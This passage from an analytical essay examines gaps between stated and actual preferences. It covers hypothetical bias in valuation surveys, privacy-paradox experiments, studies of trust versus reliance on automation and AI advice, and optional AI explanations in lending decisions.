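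Real votes avoid this problem, because everyone has to pay if a measure passes. Carson reports that surveys worded almost identically to American ballot measures predicted the results well. When researchers counted "don't know" as "no", the surveys underestimated support.

The 0.89 figure shows that survey values aren't always too high, but it isn't a general measure of their accuracy. Carson also notes that published studies tend to report ratios either close to one or very large, perhaps because researchers publish the results they expected. This pattern makes any average ratio, including Carson's, hard to trust.

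### Warnings and certainty questions

The simplest remedy is a "cheap talk" script, which warns people that respondents often overstate what they would pay and asks them to answer as if they really had to pay. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that the script works better when the good is public, when researchers also remind people of their budgets and of other things they could buy, and when the bias is large. Some experiments in which the script seemed to fail may have had little bias to remove.

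Another remedy is to ask people who say yes how certain they are, and to count hesitant answers as no. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence that this can remove the bias entirely, and sometimes overcorrect for it. The cutoff between a firm yes and a hesitant one therefore matters. Only experiments with real payments can show whether researchers have chosen the right cutoff, and Penn and Hu call for more of them.

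The Alaska survey included a gentler version, in which interviewers asked people who had voted for the plan how strongly they favoured it at that price, and let those whose support was weak change their vote.

### Telling people that their answers matter

Researchers can try to make the question less hypothetical instead of correcting the answers. A survey is "consequential" if people believe their answers may affect something they care about. In a 2007 paper, Carson and the economist Theodore Groves worked out when such a survey gives people a reason to answer truthfully.

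Suppose a government is considering a programme that would cost each household $30 in tax. Someone who values the programme at $50 gains by voting yes, because their vote makes it slightly more likely that they will get something worth $50 for $30. Someone who values it at $20 would lose $10 if it went ahead, so they gain by voting no. The question is therefore incentive-compatible, meaning that a truthful answer serves the respondent best.

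This argument depends on several conditions:

- Respondents must believe that the government might take account of the survey.
- They must expect to pay if the programme goes ahead, however they answered.
- The survey must offer one programme at one price, and the answer must not affect later offers.

The second condition fails when payment is voluntary. A person who wants a charity to protect a river has an incentive to say they would donate, because this encourages the charity to start a campaign. They can then leave the donating to others. Similarly, saying "I'd buy it" about a new product makes a company more likely to launch it, and the person can decide later whether to buy it.

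The Alaska survey met the third condition only for its first question. When the interviewer suggested a second price, some people may have suspected that the government would waste the extra money or that the cheaper version would be worse. Carson and colleagues think these suspicions lowered their estimate.

Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis found that consequentiality, cheap talk and certainty questions all helped reduce hypothetical bias. Carson goes further, claiming that well-designed consequential surveys tend, if anything, to underestimate value. But an incentive to answer truthfully only helps if people know how much they value the thing they are asked about. If Diamond and Hausman are right that many people have no settled value for a distant seabird, those people could answer honestly and still give an arbitrary figure.

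Researchers also can't always use this remedy, because they can truthfully tell people that their answers may affect a decision only when someone is prepared to take those answers into account.

### What an opinion poll about AI explanations leaves out

A typical poll about AI explanations is much further from a real choice than the Alaska survey was. Respondents say how important explanations are without being told what explanations would cost, how much explanation they would get or what will happen as a result of their answers.

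A researcher can correct a stated payment of $13.50 for hypothetical bias by dividing it by 1.35, but can't do the same to a rating of "very important" or to the share of people who chose it. The evidence on hypothetical bias suggests that such answers overstate what people would give up for explanations, but it doesn't show by how much.

Without a stated quantity, it is hard to tell whether respondents value explanations or only approve of them. A poll could distinguish these by offering half of its respondents a short explanation of important decisions only, and the other half a detailed explanation of every decision. If both groups gave the same answers, they would probably be expressing approval of explanations in general.

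The ratings of AI explanations varied with the seriousness of the decision, which is some evidence that people weren't just responding to a pleasant-sounding word. However, each person rated many uses of AI and could see that they differed. Arrow and colleagues rejected this kind of design for testing scope because it pushes people towards consistent answers that they might not give if they saw only one case. They did think surveys were better at measuring relative demand than absolute demand. On that view, the finding that people care more about explanations in parole cases than in photo albums deserves more trust than the average rating.

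People who think a poll has no effect have little reason to consider their answers carefully. Those who think companies may respond to it have a good reason to ask for explanations, because they can have the option at no extra charge and decide later whether to use it. Someone could therefore truthfully ask for an explanation button and almost never press it.

Records of who presses the button can also leave out some of the value of explanations. A patient may want a hospital's AI system to be able to explain itself to doctors and inspectors without ever wanting to read an explanation. Counting clicks would put the value of that ability to the patient at zero, just as counting visitors to Prince William Sound would leave out most of what Americans lost in the spill.

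A health service deciding whether to require explanations could ask a better question by describing the explanations, saying how much they would add to each household's tax bill, and truthfully telling respondents that the results would inform the decision. It could vary the tax amount between respondents. The answers would show how much the public would pay for the rule, but not how many patients would read the explanations.

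## Privacy: valued in surveys, traded for small rewards

Almost everyone regularly decides whether to give up personal data, so researchers can compare what people say about privacy with what they do. Many people who say they care a great deal about privacy hand over personal information for a small discount or for nothing. Researchers call this mismatch the "privacy paradox".

The privacy experiments support more than one reading. One is that people don't really want privacy and only say they do when asked. If so, the same may be true of AI explanations, which people also praise in surveys but often leave unopened.

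### A sales assistant with 56 questions

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) describes one of the earliest experiments, held in Berlin in December 2000. Participants, nearly all students, were invited to shop online for a camera or a winter jacket, with a chance of a 60% discount. They first filled in a privacy questionnaire and signed a statement accepting that an outside organisation would receive their data. Some read that the researchers did not know what the organisation would do with the data.

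In the shop, an animated assistant called Luci asked them 56 questions. Some were about the product, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted. Others were deliberately intrusive, such as how photogenic or conceited shoppers thought they were. Shoppers could decline any question by clicking "no answer".

About 30% of the 171 people in the analysis were "privacy fundamentalists", who had expressed strong concern about every kind of personal information. They still answered 86% of Luci's questions, only ten percentage points fewer than the least concerned group.

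Luci also invited shoppers to leave their home address, without giving any reason. Here, people's answers to the questionnaire matched their behaviour much better:

| Attitude in the questionnaire | Gave a home address |
|---|---|
| Only marginally concerned | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| Worried about profiles of their interests and habits | 16 of 45 (36%) |
| Privacy fundamentalists | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Worried about revealing their identity | 8 of 34 (24%) |

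Spiekermann and colleagues found it alarming that so many people volunteered an address, but the least concerned shoppers were more than twice as likely to do so as the fundamentalists. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that people disclosed the same amount whether their concern was high or low. That is roughly true of answers to Luci's questions but not of the addresses. Perhaps shoppers mainly wanted to avoid being identifiable, and saw little harm in telling an unnamed company about their taste in cameras.

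### Pizza and digital wallets at MIT

In 2014, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched a project to encourage its undergraduates to experiment with the digital currency Bitcoin. For *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment within the project as thousands of students chose digital wallets, the software for holding and spending the currency. They compared these choices with what the students had said about privacy.

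The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered pizza in return. This small reward sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

The choice of wallet affected students' privacy, including how much companies and the government could monitor them. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order influenced which wallet students adopted, often in sharp contrast with their stated preferences. Because the order was random, students who saw a given wallet first had, on average, the same views on privacy as those who saw it lower down, so the difference in their choices must have come from the order of the list.

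Students who learned more about the privacy trade-offs were just as likely to go against their stated preferences, while reassuring but irrelevant information made people more willing to give up data. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people say they dislike losing their privacy but generally seem unwilling to take "expensive actions or even very small actions" to preserve it.

The pizza offer is weak evidence of how students valued their own privacy, because the addresses were their friends' and a student may have thought that a friend wouldn't mind. The wallet choices are better evidence. A strong preference for privacy would presumably have survived a change in the order of the list, so many students probably had weak preferences or didn't think the wallets differed enough to be worth comparing. But students gained nothing by choosing the first wallet listed, so the effect of the order,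 unlike the pizza offer, can't show what they valued more than privacy.

### One choice, two prices

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) showed that the value people appear to place on privacy can depend on what they start with. In the study, 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh took a short survey in return for a gift card. One kind of card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link the shopper's name to her purchases.

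Some shoppers received one of the cards and could swap it for the other. The rest chose between the two, and the researchers varied which card they described first.

| How the researchers offered the cards | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Shopper already had the $10 card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, $10 card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Shopper already had the $12 card | 9.7% |

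Every shopper could leave with either $10 and her privacy or $12 without it. If she preferred the first outcome, she should have chosen it regardless of which card she was holding. Swapping took almost no effort, because both bins of cards were within reach.

The top row suggests that about half of shoppers valued the privacy of their purchases at more than $2, while the bottom row suggests that fewer than one in ten did. Acquisti and colleagues point out that the two figures can't both reflect people's true preferences. Their main explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Shoppers who started with the anonymous card saw swapping as losing their privacy, while those who started with the $12 card saw it as losing $2.

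The order of the descriptions seemed to matter as well, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

People face both kinds of choice in daily life. A supermarket loyalty card gives them a discount in exchange for data they would otherwise keep private. With anonymous web browsing, they can protect data they would otherwise reveal, but their downloads are slower. A researcher who studies only the second kind of choice will tend to conclude that people care little about privacy.

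### Concern does predict behaviour, but weakly

The privacy paradox can mean either that most people express concern about privacy and most disclose their data anyway, or that people who are more concerned disclose just as much as everyone else.

In one experiment that Cofone describes, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. Those two figures don't show whether the people who refused were more concerned than the rest. If they were, stated concern would still help predict who refuses.

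*Online privacy concerns and privacy management*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues, combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who were more concerned about privacy were less likely to share information or use online services, and more likely to take steps to protect themselves. Privacy concern did not predict whether people used social networks.

Privacy concern is only weakly related to sharing. *Does the privacy paradox exist?* (Dienlin and Sun, 2021) gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to −0.07 for the correlation in that meta-analysis. Suppose the true correlation is −0.125, the middle of that range, and half of all people share some piece of information. Then about 44% of the more concerned half would share it, compared with 56% of the less concerned half. Knowing that someone is concerned would only slightly improve a guess about whether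 they share.

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Yu and colleagues claimed to confirm the paradox. They reported that concern had no significant direct effect on disclosure in a model that also included people's intention to disclose. Dienlin and Sun object that concern may work by changing intentions. If worried people decide to share less and then do so, comparing people with the same intentions will hide most of the effect. In the same data, the simple correlation between concern and disclosure was small but statistically significant, at −0.063. People who thought sharing was risky also shared less, with a correlation of −0.165.

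Dienlin and Sun also found errors in the statistics that Yu and colleagues used to choose between models. Dienlin and Sun are right that the 2020 analysis doesn't establish a paradox, but its data don't show a strong link between privacy concern and behaviour either.

Much of the behaviour in this research is also self-reported. Dienlin and Sun note that the studies Yu and colleagues combined typically asked people about their attitudes and their disclosures at the same time. People who say they worry about privacy may also like to describe themselves as careful, so the correlation between their stated concern and what they actually do could be even weaker.

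### Caring in general and deciding in particular

The legal scholar Daniel Solove thinks the paradox is an illusion. As Cofone summarises the argument, researchers have failed to distinguish general attitudes from particular decisions, and their experiments don't account for how much those decisions depend on context. For example, someone can care deeply about who sees their medical records without minding if a coffee chain knows their favourite drink.

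This fits the shoppers in Berlin, whose concern seemed to affect whether they gave an address more than whether they discussed cameras. It also fits the surveys on AI, where people considered explanations much more important for parole decisions than for organising pictures. Someone who asks for explainable AI but never opens a photo app's explanations isn't contradicting themselves.

If Solove is right that caring about privacy is compatible with almost any particular disclosure, people who value privacy but share their data aren't being inconsistent. But general survey questions are then less useful for predicting what people will share, and researchers need to ask about the specific disclosure. Solove's argument also doesn't explain the gift card results. The data, the recipient and the $2 at stake were the same for everyone, yet people's choices depended on which card they started with.

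### Temptation or uncertainty

Some economists think people intend to protect their privacy but give in to temptation when a reward is in front of them. Cofone argues instead that people don't know enough about the risks. When they hand over data, they often can't tell who will use it or what harm might follow, so they have little to weigh against an immediate benefit.

The two accounts make different predictions about what people will pay for. Someone who expects to give in to temptation should be willing to pay to lock in the private option early, while someone unsure about the risks should be willing to pay to wait for more information.

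To test this, Cofone offered 357 Americans a choice of two Starbucks vouchers. One was worth $7, but a promotional website would publish the person's name and favourite drink. The other was worth $5, and this information would stay private. People could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the website, and the vouchers arrived at the same time either way. Waiting reduced the value of both vouchers by $1 in one group, while choosing immediately did so in another.

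| | Chose privacy immediately | Chose disclosure immediately | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing immediately cost $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, which suggests that uncertainty explains their choices better than temptation does. But the evidence is weak, because seventeen people paid $1 to wait and twelve paid $1 to lock in privacy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

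Cofone gives more weight to the increase in the share of people who waited, from 22% when waiting was free to 61% when choosing immediately cost $1. However, those people got an extra dollar for choosing by email a week later, and the voucher would have arrived no sooner if they had chosen at once, so waiting was a good deal whether or not they felt uncertain. Charging people to wait also couldn't have had such a large effect, because it could lower the share who waited by at most 22 percentage points.

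Uncertainty could still explain many privacy decisions outside the experiment. Cofone recommends clearer information about what companies do with data, which seems to conflict with the MIT finding that more information didn't help. But people can't learn from a notice what will happen to their data in ten years. Cofone's other main proposal, a right to have data deleted later, doesn't require them to know this in advance.

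People who skip AI explanations probably face less uncertainty of this kind. Giving away data may cause harm years later without the person ever finding out why, whereas someone who opens an explanation can usually tell within a minute whether it was worth reading. People who skip explanations may still not know how often the AI is wrong, and therefore how much they risk by not checking.

### Resigned or indifferent

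Another explanation is that people want privacy but have given up on getting it. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey that Cofone cites, 81% of respondents thought the risks of data collection by companies outweighed the benefits, and the survey's title described Americans as "feeling lack of control over their personal information". Other scholars Cofone cites blame manipulation and the power imbalance between users and companies.

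A resigned person and an indifferent person may both click "accept", so counting clicks can't distinguish them. A better test is to offer them free protection that they believe works. The resigned person should take it, while the indifferent person has no particular reason to.

Cofone describes an experiment that comes close to this test. Shoppers chose between two online stores that were the same except that one asked for more sensitive information. When the prices were equal, the shoppers showed no preference. They could have protected their data without paying more, so resignation is a poor explanation for their choices.

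But perhaps they weren't thinking about privacy when they chose. In another experiment, which Acquisti and colleagues describe, shoppers paid a moderate premium to buy from stores with better privacy protection when the researchers displayed privacy information prominently, but paid no premium when it was less prominent. So some people who look indifferent might act on their concern if they noticed they had a choice.

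Acquisti and colleagues also suggest that resignation could reinforce itself, because people who feel they have little privacy value it less, give away more data, and then feel they have even less privacy. Their gift card experiment offers some support for the first step, since shoppers who started without anonymity rarely paid for it. But it didn't follow shoppers over time, so it can't show whether giving up data made anyone care less about privacy later.

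### When refusing is easy

Website cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept or refuse tracking, better show what people do when refusing is easy. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the banners people saw across thousands of websites over a week. When the design didn't push people towards either answer, they accepted all cookies more than half of the time.

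Neither difficulty in refusing nor a design that favoured "accept" can explain those acceptances. Some people probably didn't mind the tracking, while others may have believed that refusing would make no difference. But a substantial share of choices were refusals, so people do sometimes act to protect their privacy.

When Farronato and colleagues put cookie banner options behind extra clicks, many people switched to whichever choice was easier to reach. Reordering the options or highlighting them in different colours had very little effect, whereas the order of the wallets did matter at MIT. Perhaps this is because most people have seen hundreds of cookie banners and know what they want to press, while few of the students would have chosen a Bitcoin wallet before.

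Many users closed the banner without choosing anything, so the website's default setting determined whether it could track them. Counting them as having consented or refused would reflect that default more than their preferences.

Farronato and colleagues estimate that people would benefit much more from setting their tracking preference once in the browser than from better banners, because they would save the time spent deciding again at every site. Someone may care about tracking but not enough to keep answering questions about it.

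The design of a choice can therefore create a gap between what people say and what they do, even when they meant what they said. Suppose 3% of an AI chatbot's users open an explanation that is two clicks away. That figure alone doesn't show why the others left it closed. To learn more, the company could randomly give some users a clearly labelled button beside each answer. If 30% of them opened the explanation, the extra click and less visible position would account for much of the apparent lack of interest. If the figure stayed at 3%, weak demand would be a much better explanation.

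## Automation: reported trust and actual use

Pilots and factory operators had to decide whether to rely on machines long before people turned to chatbots for advice. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, expected trust to explain many of these decisions. People who report more trust in a system tend to rely on it more, but the link is loose, and trust can change without any measurable change in behaviour.

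### Misuse, disuse and knowing why a machine fails

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), described two ways of using automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, as when a pilot stops checking the autopilot. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help, and they blamed much of it on false alarms. Researchers who study AI advice now call these overreliance and underreliance.

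Disuse can be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a warning system monitors 1,000 flights, one of which is in danger. The system catches that one but also gives a false warning on 1% of the others, or about ten flights. It is correct on about 99% of flights, but about ten of its eleven warnings are false. A crew that has learned this may respond slowly to the next warning, and telling them to trust the system more wouldn't make its warnings more informative.

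Lee and See's model gives trust a central role, but it still predicts only a moderate correlation between trust and behaviour. In the model, trust shapes intentions, which in turn shape behaviour, and each step weakens the connection. For example, if trust correlates with intention at 0.7, intention correlates with behaviour at 0.7, and trust affects behaviour only through intention, then trust will correlate with behaviour at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7).

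*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), one of the best-known early studies of explanations, suggested that they affect both trust and reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students pictures of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more.

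Perhaps people are less likely to take a mistake as a sign that the machine is broken when they know what causes it. But the explanation also raised trust when the aid didn't warrant it. Like the explanations of used-car prices described earlier, it made people more willing to accept advice without making them better at recognising good advice.

### How closely trust and reliance go together

Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed automation research in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation between people's trust in a system and their use of it was quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as use did.

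A recent experiment on AI advice found a somewhat closer link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics", with the help of a language model. The model predicted whether each claim was true and stated how certain it was. Participants could use its prediction or say that the claim needed more research. They could also open two documents containing the evidence the model had used. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the predictions were wrong.

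After the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system. The researchers compared these answers with how often participants had followed the model's advice and how often they reported basing a decision on its explanation or on the evidence.

| Behaviour | Correlation with reported trust | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | 0.425 | 18% |
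| Said they used the explanation | 0.26 | 7% |
| Said they used the evidence | −0.29 | 8% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Differences in trust account for about 18% of the differences in how often people followed the advice. The other 82% comes from everything else that varied between participants, which might include luck, caution and knowledge of the claims.

If trust and reliance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.425 means that about 64% of people with above-average trust would also follow advice more often than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A company that knew its users' trust scores could guess better than chance which of them relied on its product most, but would often be wrong.

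The true relationship could be stronger than this. Eight decisions give only a rough measure of how much someone relies on advice, and random error in either measure weakens the observed correlation. If 60% of the variation in the eight-decision score and 90% of the variation in the trust score reflected real differences between people, the underlying correlation would be about 0.58, and trust would explain about a third of the variation in reliance.

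Other features of the experiment may have made trust look like a better predictor than it is. Participants reported their trust after making their decisions, so some may have inferred their trust from having just followed the system. The questionnaire also covered people's intention to rely on the system as well as their beliefs about it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that presents the same experiment, calls the answers "subjective reliance" for this reason. People's intention to rely on a system is probably related to whether they rely on it.

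Both accounts of the experiment also report correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 between trust and following advice within the three groups of participants. These can't be right if the overall correlation is 0.425, because the groups barely differed in trust or reliance. Their average is −0.29, which matches the overall correlation between trust and using the evidence, so the figures probably belong to that comparison.

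### Explanations for the trusting, evidence for the doubtful

People who trusted the fact-checking system tended to use its explanations, while people who distrusted it tended to use the evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This makes sense because the explanations come from the system they doubt, while the documents let them check it.

People who say in surveys that AI should explain itself may want a way to check its answers more than they want the AI's own explanation. A product that offered only the explanation might disappoint the most sceptical users, who have the most reason to ask for one.

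The three groups in the experiment saw different kinds of explanation. One group read reasons for the model's verdict, another read reasons for its level of certainty, and a control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. People rated both kinds of reasons as more helpful than the bare restatement. But the groups followed advice at similar rates:

| Explanation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Opened all the evidence |
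|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Restatement only | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The differences in following advice were small enough to be due to chance, but participants who were shown explanations were less likely to open all the documents. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation often gave people enough information to decide. This means that some participants relied on the system's own summary instead of checking it.

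Even so, all but three of the 208 participants opened some evidence. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, between 10% and 28% of people followed a link to another page. The difference is probably due in part to the evidence here being one click away in the same window, and the same would apply to an explanation button.

The task also encouraged checking. Participants had to decide whether a prediction was fit to release, and they had up to five minutes for each claim. In a pilot that asked only whether each claim was true, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's predictions and explanations, so the researchers changed the question to make participants consider the AI. Participants opened the evidence at a high rate when checking was easy and part of the job, but someone asking a chatbot a quick question at home may behave quite differently.

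### Keeping decisions that the AI would make better

Participants in the fact-checking experiment earned £4.50 however well they did. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) made reliance matter more by linking it to pay. They asked 360 people, about 89% of whom said they knew little or nothing about the subject, to judge whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous.

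Participants first practised on five mushrooms, with charts showing how much each feature had affected the AI's prediction. Half could also change the features and see how the prediction changed. They then faced 20 new mushrooms without seeing any predictions. For each one, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to the AI.

People kept 65% of the decisions for themselves and got 44.8% of those wrong. The AI got about 20% of its decisions wrong. A correct answer earned 15 points, and a mistake cost either 10 or 25 points, depending on the group. Those error rates imply the following average score per mushroom:

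| Penalty for a mistake | Person decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | +3.8 | +10.1 |
| 25 points | −2.9 | +7.1 |

People who faced the larger penalty lost points on average when they decided for themselves, yet they didn't delegate detectably more than the other group. Being able to experiment with the charts didn't detectably change how much people delegated either. People who delegated more tended to finish with more points.

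Participants' choices don't prove that they distrusted the AI. They had seen only five of its predictions, too few to judge its accuracy well. Some may also have enjoyed the task or preferred to be responsible for their own mistakes, since at most £2 of their pay depended on the score.

By the end, most participants said they tended to trust it. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that reported trust does not accurately reflect what people do. However, a low average rate of delegation can't establish this, because the most trusting people might still delegate most often. Similarly, widespread disclosure of data can't show that privacy concern is irrelevant.

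A better test is whether people who delegated more also reported more trust, and this link was very weak. The reported statistics imply that delegation explained only about 1% of the variation in trust at the end of the experiment, after accounting for chart type and penalty size. The corresponding figure in the fact-checking experiment was 18%.

Delegating is a more demanding form of reliance than accepting a recommendation. The fact-checkers could read the model's prediction before deciding whether to use it, while the mushroom pickers had to commit to an answer they hadn't seen. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also measured trust with a single question, which gives a noisier score than a full questionnaire. It is hard to say how much of the gap between 18% and 1% comes from these differences.

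The participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right, so their trust may have risen because they saw the AI do well. *Will We Trust What We Don’t Understand?* tested the effects of outcome feedback and model interpretability on trust in a prediction task. It found that feedback raised trust more reliably, while interpretability led to no robust improvement.

### Less trust, but no more editing

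If trust causes reliance, reducing trust should change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) offered a chance to test this with 26 researchers who used a language model to answer questions about scientific papers and then edited text the model had written. Each researcher did one task with ordinary source citations and another with PaperTrail, an interface that breaks the model's answers into separate claims and matches them to claims and evidence in the papers. It also points out claims the papers don't support and relevant material the model left out.

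The researchers trusted the language model significantly less after using PaperTrail. But they were no less confident in their finished text and didn't change the model's draft measurably more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people kept relying on the model because checking and rewriting the text was hard work. Participants liked the idea of the detailed breakdown, but it cluttered the screen, and they had limited time.

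This fits Lee and See's model, in which circumstances can prevent people from acting on their intentions. For example, a researcher may suspect a paragraph contains an error but have no time to find it.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the original text into the edited version, adjusted for length. Correcting "rose" to "fell" takes four replacements and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while rewording an accurate sentence can take fifty. Someone who used PaperTrail to find and fix one serious error might therefore appear to have relied on the model almost completely. Counting how many of the model's errors people corrected would better measure whether their caution affected their work.

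The sample was also small. A experiment with 26 people using both interfaces would often miss a change in editing smaller than about half a standard deviation. PaperTrail may therefore have had some effect on editing, although its effect on trust was clearly easier to detect.

### Second-guessing at a fashion company

Allocators at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, decide how many of each product to send to each store. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment there to compare two models that recommended quantities (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*).

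According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, allocators received recommendations from a simple model for half of the decisions and from a machine-learning model for the other half. The simple model took a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and allocators could understand how it reached its figures. The machine-learning model, which was opaque to them, used 16 weeks of sales as well as information about promotions and holidays.

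The allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often, and they performed better when they used it. DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 employees, including ten decision-makers, to find out why. When the simple model recommended a surprising number, allocators looked for the reason and often made up a story connecting the sales figures to the recommendation. This convinced them they understood the problem well enough to overrule the model. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

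For example, an allocator might see a high recommendation for a handbag, remember that a group of tourists bought several two weeks earlier, and decide that the model was overestimating demand. An allocator using the opaque model would have no such figure to dispute.

But the models differed in the information they used as well as in how easy they were to understand. Suppose a store sold 100, 110 and 120 bags in the last three weeks, and the simple model weights the most recent week at 50%, the week before at 30% and the earliest at 20%. It will recommend about 113 bags. If a big promotion starts on Monday, an allocator who knows that the model doesn't account for promotions should overrule it and send more. The opaque model would already have taken the promotion into account.

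DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as performing similarly, which answers part of this objection. According to Brown, overruling the simple model when the two performed similarly led to more stockouts, lower sales and lower revenue. The allocators' corrections therefore seem to have done harm, which would be surprising if they had only been adding useful facts about holidays and promotions.

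This still doesn't show that allocators made the corrections because they could understand the model. Those who knew that the simple model ignored holidays could have got into the habit of adjusting it and kept doing so in ordinary weeks, when no adjustment was needed. They may also have given its advice little weight because they could have worked out a three-week average themselves.

The allocators also knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano et al. consider this an important part of the result, arguing that people who are uncertain look to others with similar experience, so the involvement of respected peers made the model easier to accept. In their account, allocators also accepted it because they couldn't examine its reasoning for faults.

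The experiment can't separate these two causes. To do that, a study would need to use the same machine-learning model throughout, explain its recommendations to only some allocators, and tell only some in each group that colleagues had helped build it. If the explanation reduced acceptance whether or not allocators knew that colleagues had helped, that would be much better evidence that understanding a model leads people to second-guess it.

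Brown writes that allocators "trusted" the opaque model more, but accepting a recommendation is a sign of reliance, not necessarily trust. A person may accept a number they don't much trust because they have no specific reason to object. Lee and See argued that trust affects reliance most when people can't fully understand a system. Once they can see how it works, they can use that knowledge to decide whether to rely on it.

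Wanting an explanation could therefore predict less reliance. Someone who asks how a model works so that they can correct it will probably reject its advice whenever they find a fault. Whether this improves decisions depends on how well they spot real faults. The Tapestry allocators seem to have overestimated their ability to do so.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) supports parts of this account. In its field experiment, explanations based on the features behind a prediction let people's existing beliefs influence how they judged the prediction. This led to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already thinks. An allocator with firm views about handbags could use an explanation in the same way, accepting recommendations that fit those views and finding fault with the rest.

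Interpretable models can also have the opposite effect and lead people to rely on them too much. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* found this by comparing decisions made with interpretable and black-box models while accounting for people's prior beliefs, though the extent of overreliance varied between models. Experience may explain some of the conflict with the Tapestry result. Tapestry's allocators had their own ideas about what would sell and could use a simple model's workings to defend them, whereas someone new to a task has less knowledge with which to question a plausible explanation.

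People can also reject advice because their goals differ from the one the system was built to serve. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied how managers at the fashion retailer Zara used a system that recommended prices for clearance sales. They describe users' lack of trust as a major obstacle to such tools. IESE Insight reports that managers at times ignored more than half of the recommendations, often by cutting prices when the system recommended leaving them unchanged. Managers who ignored more of the recommendations earned less revenue.

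The managers were used to weekly reports on unsold stock and tried to clear nearly all of it. The system set prices to maximise revenue over the whole sale, which could mean keeping them higher at first. Explaining how it forecast demand wouldn't have resolved this difference in goals, because a manager could have believed every forecast and still cut prices to clear the stock.

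## Loan and pricing decisions where reading the explanation was optional

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers decided who would see an explanation. Other experiments let participants choose, which shows how many people want an explanation enough to ask for it. In two of these, one on loans and one on rental prices, only about half of the participants asked for one.

### Two borrowers and an optional explanation

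In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender. Each participant considered two real, unemployed people who wanted to borrow $10,000. An AI model had rated one a low risk and the other a high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or approve both. The lender carried out a participant's decision if a random draw selected it.

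*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the plan Chan registered before the study, called for 2,500 participants, half of whom would have a stake in whether the loans were repaid. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study on the website Altiorem, that half was offered a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment, and the other half a fixed $0.50.

Before deciding, many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating itself. The most detailed explanations used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the facts the model used. Suppose a model gives an average applicant a 20% risk of default. An employment gap alone would raise this to 30%, a low income alone to 25%, and the two together to 45%. The gap adds 10 points if it comes before income in the calculation and 20 if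 it comes after, so SHAP assigns it the average, 15. Income adds 5 or 15 points, for an average of 10. SHAP can also show how much being a woman added to a borrower's estimated risk.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the rating, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. The two figures come partly from different people, because the study plan gave fewer participants a choice about the rating than about the explanation.

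Participants whose pay depended on loan repayment were more likely than the neutral group to look at the rating, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Altiorem also reports this gap as a 19.5% increase, which implies that about 45% of the neutral group avoided the explanation, compared with 54% of those paid on repayment. These figures suggest slightly more interest in explanations than the overall result, in which 45% chose to see them, perhaps because they cover only some versions of the experiment.

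### Avoiding evidence of discrimination

The participants whose dollar depended on repayment may have thought the AI's rating was all they needed, since it already indicated which borrower was safer.

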